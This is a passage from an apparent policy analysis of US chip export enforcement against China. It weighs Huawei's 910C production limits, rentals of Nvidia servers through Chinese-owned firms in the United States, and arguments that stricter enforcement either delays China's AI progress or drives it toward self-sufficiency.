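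Huawei can't fill the gap quickly. Replacing 240,000 H100e would take about 310,000 of its 910C chips by rated speed, or 400,000 if each delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek's researchers measured. That is about as many as Huawei would make in all of 2025 in CFR's median case. Buyers were already scrambling for Huawei chips in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*, so extra orders from former buyers of smuggled chips would mostly delay other Chinese customers' orders.

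Chinese-owned companies can also buy the chips inside the United States, where the sale needs no export licence. CBS News found two such companies in California. RiCloud AI belongs to a company with headquarters in Shenzhen and became an Nvidia partner within ten weeks of its founding. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 B300 servers to a Taiwanese company known mainly for selling whisky. The US government has not accused RiCloud of wrongdoing. The second company, Aivres, is not blacklisted itself, but it belongs to the Inspur group, parts of which are on the Entity List. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026.

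Those 300 servers hold 2,400 chips, which on the same rough assumption could run about 28,000 agents, nearly enough for the laboratory. Nothing suggests that the servers are in China. As long as they stay abroad, they count as rented capacity, and running stolen weights on rented capacity is risky. A Chinese company that wants to train its own models does not face that risk, so tighter enforcement is likely to push more ordinary demand into rentals. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills in the defence package, includes provisions against such rentals.

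### Delay or self-sufficiency

The case for delay rests on the gap in chip manufacturing. According to CFR, even on very aggressive assumptions Huawei would make only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027, while China's demand grows exponentially. If so, China can't easily replace the smuggled chips that enforcement stops, and the slow-growth column is the better guide. Two years is a long time in AI, and with fewer chips China could run fewer copies of a model and would have less computing power to train the next one.

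There are two arguments against stronger enforcement. The first is that it comes too late, because several hundred thousand smuggled chips are already running. The price of five-year-old A100s suggests that these chips will remain useful for years. This argument seems decisive for espionage and cyberattacks. The second is that scarcity drives Chinese companies to Huawei, which gives it the revenue and experience to catch up. Nvidia's chief executive has argued that Chinese firms could get by with larger numbers of less efficient chips, because China has plenty of clean energy.

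The second version of the argument is weaker in the short term. CFR says that Huawei can't make enough 910Cs to meet existing demand because memory and chipmaking equipment limit its output. More customers won't remove either constraint soon. Beijing was also urging companies to avoid the H20 when they could buy it legally, so it would probably pursue self-sufficiency however well the United States policed smuggling. The argument gets stronger over five or ten years, since engineers who have to make Huawei's software work will improve it, and their successors may see no reason to switch back.
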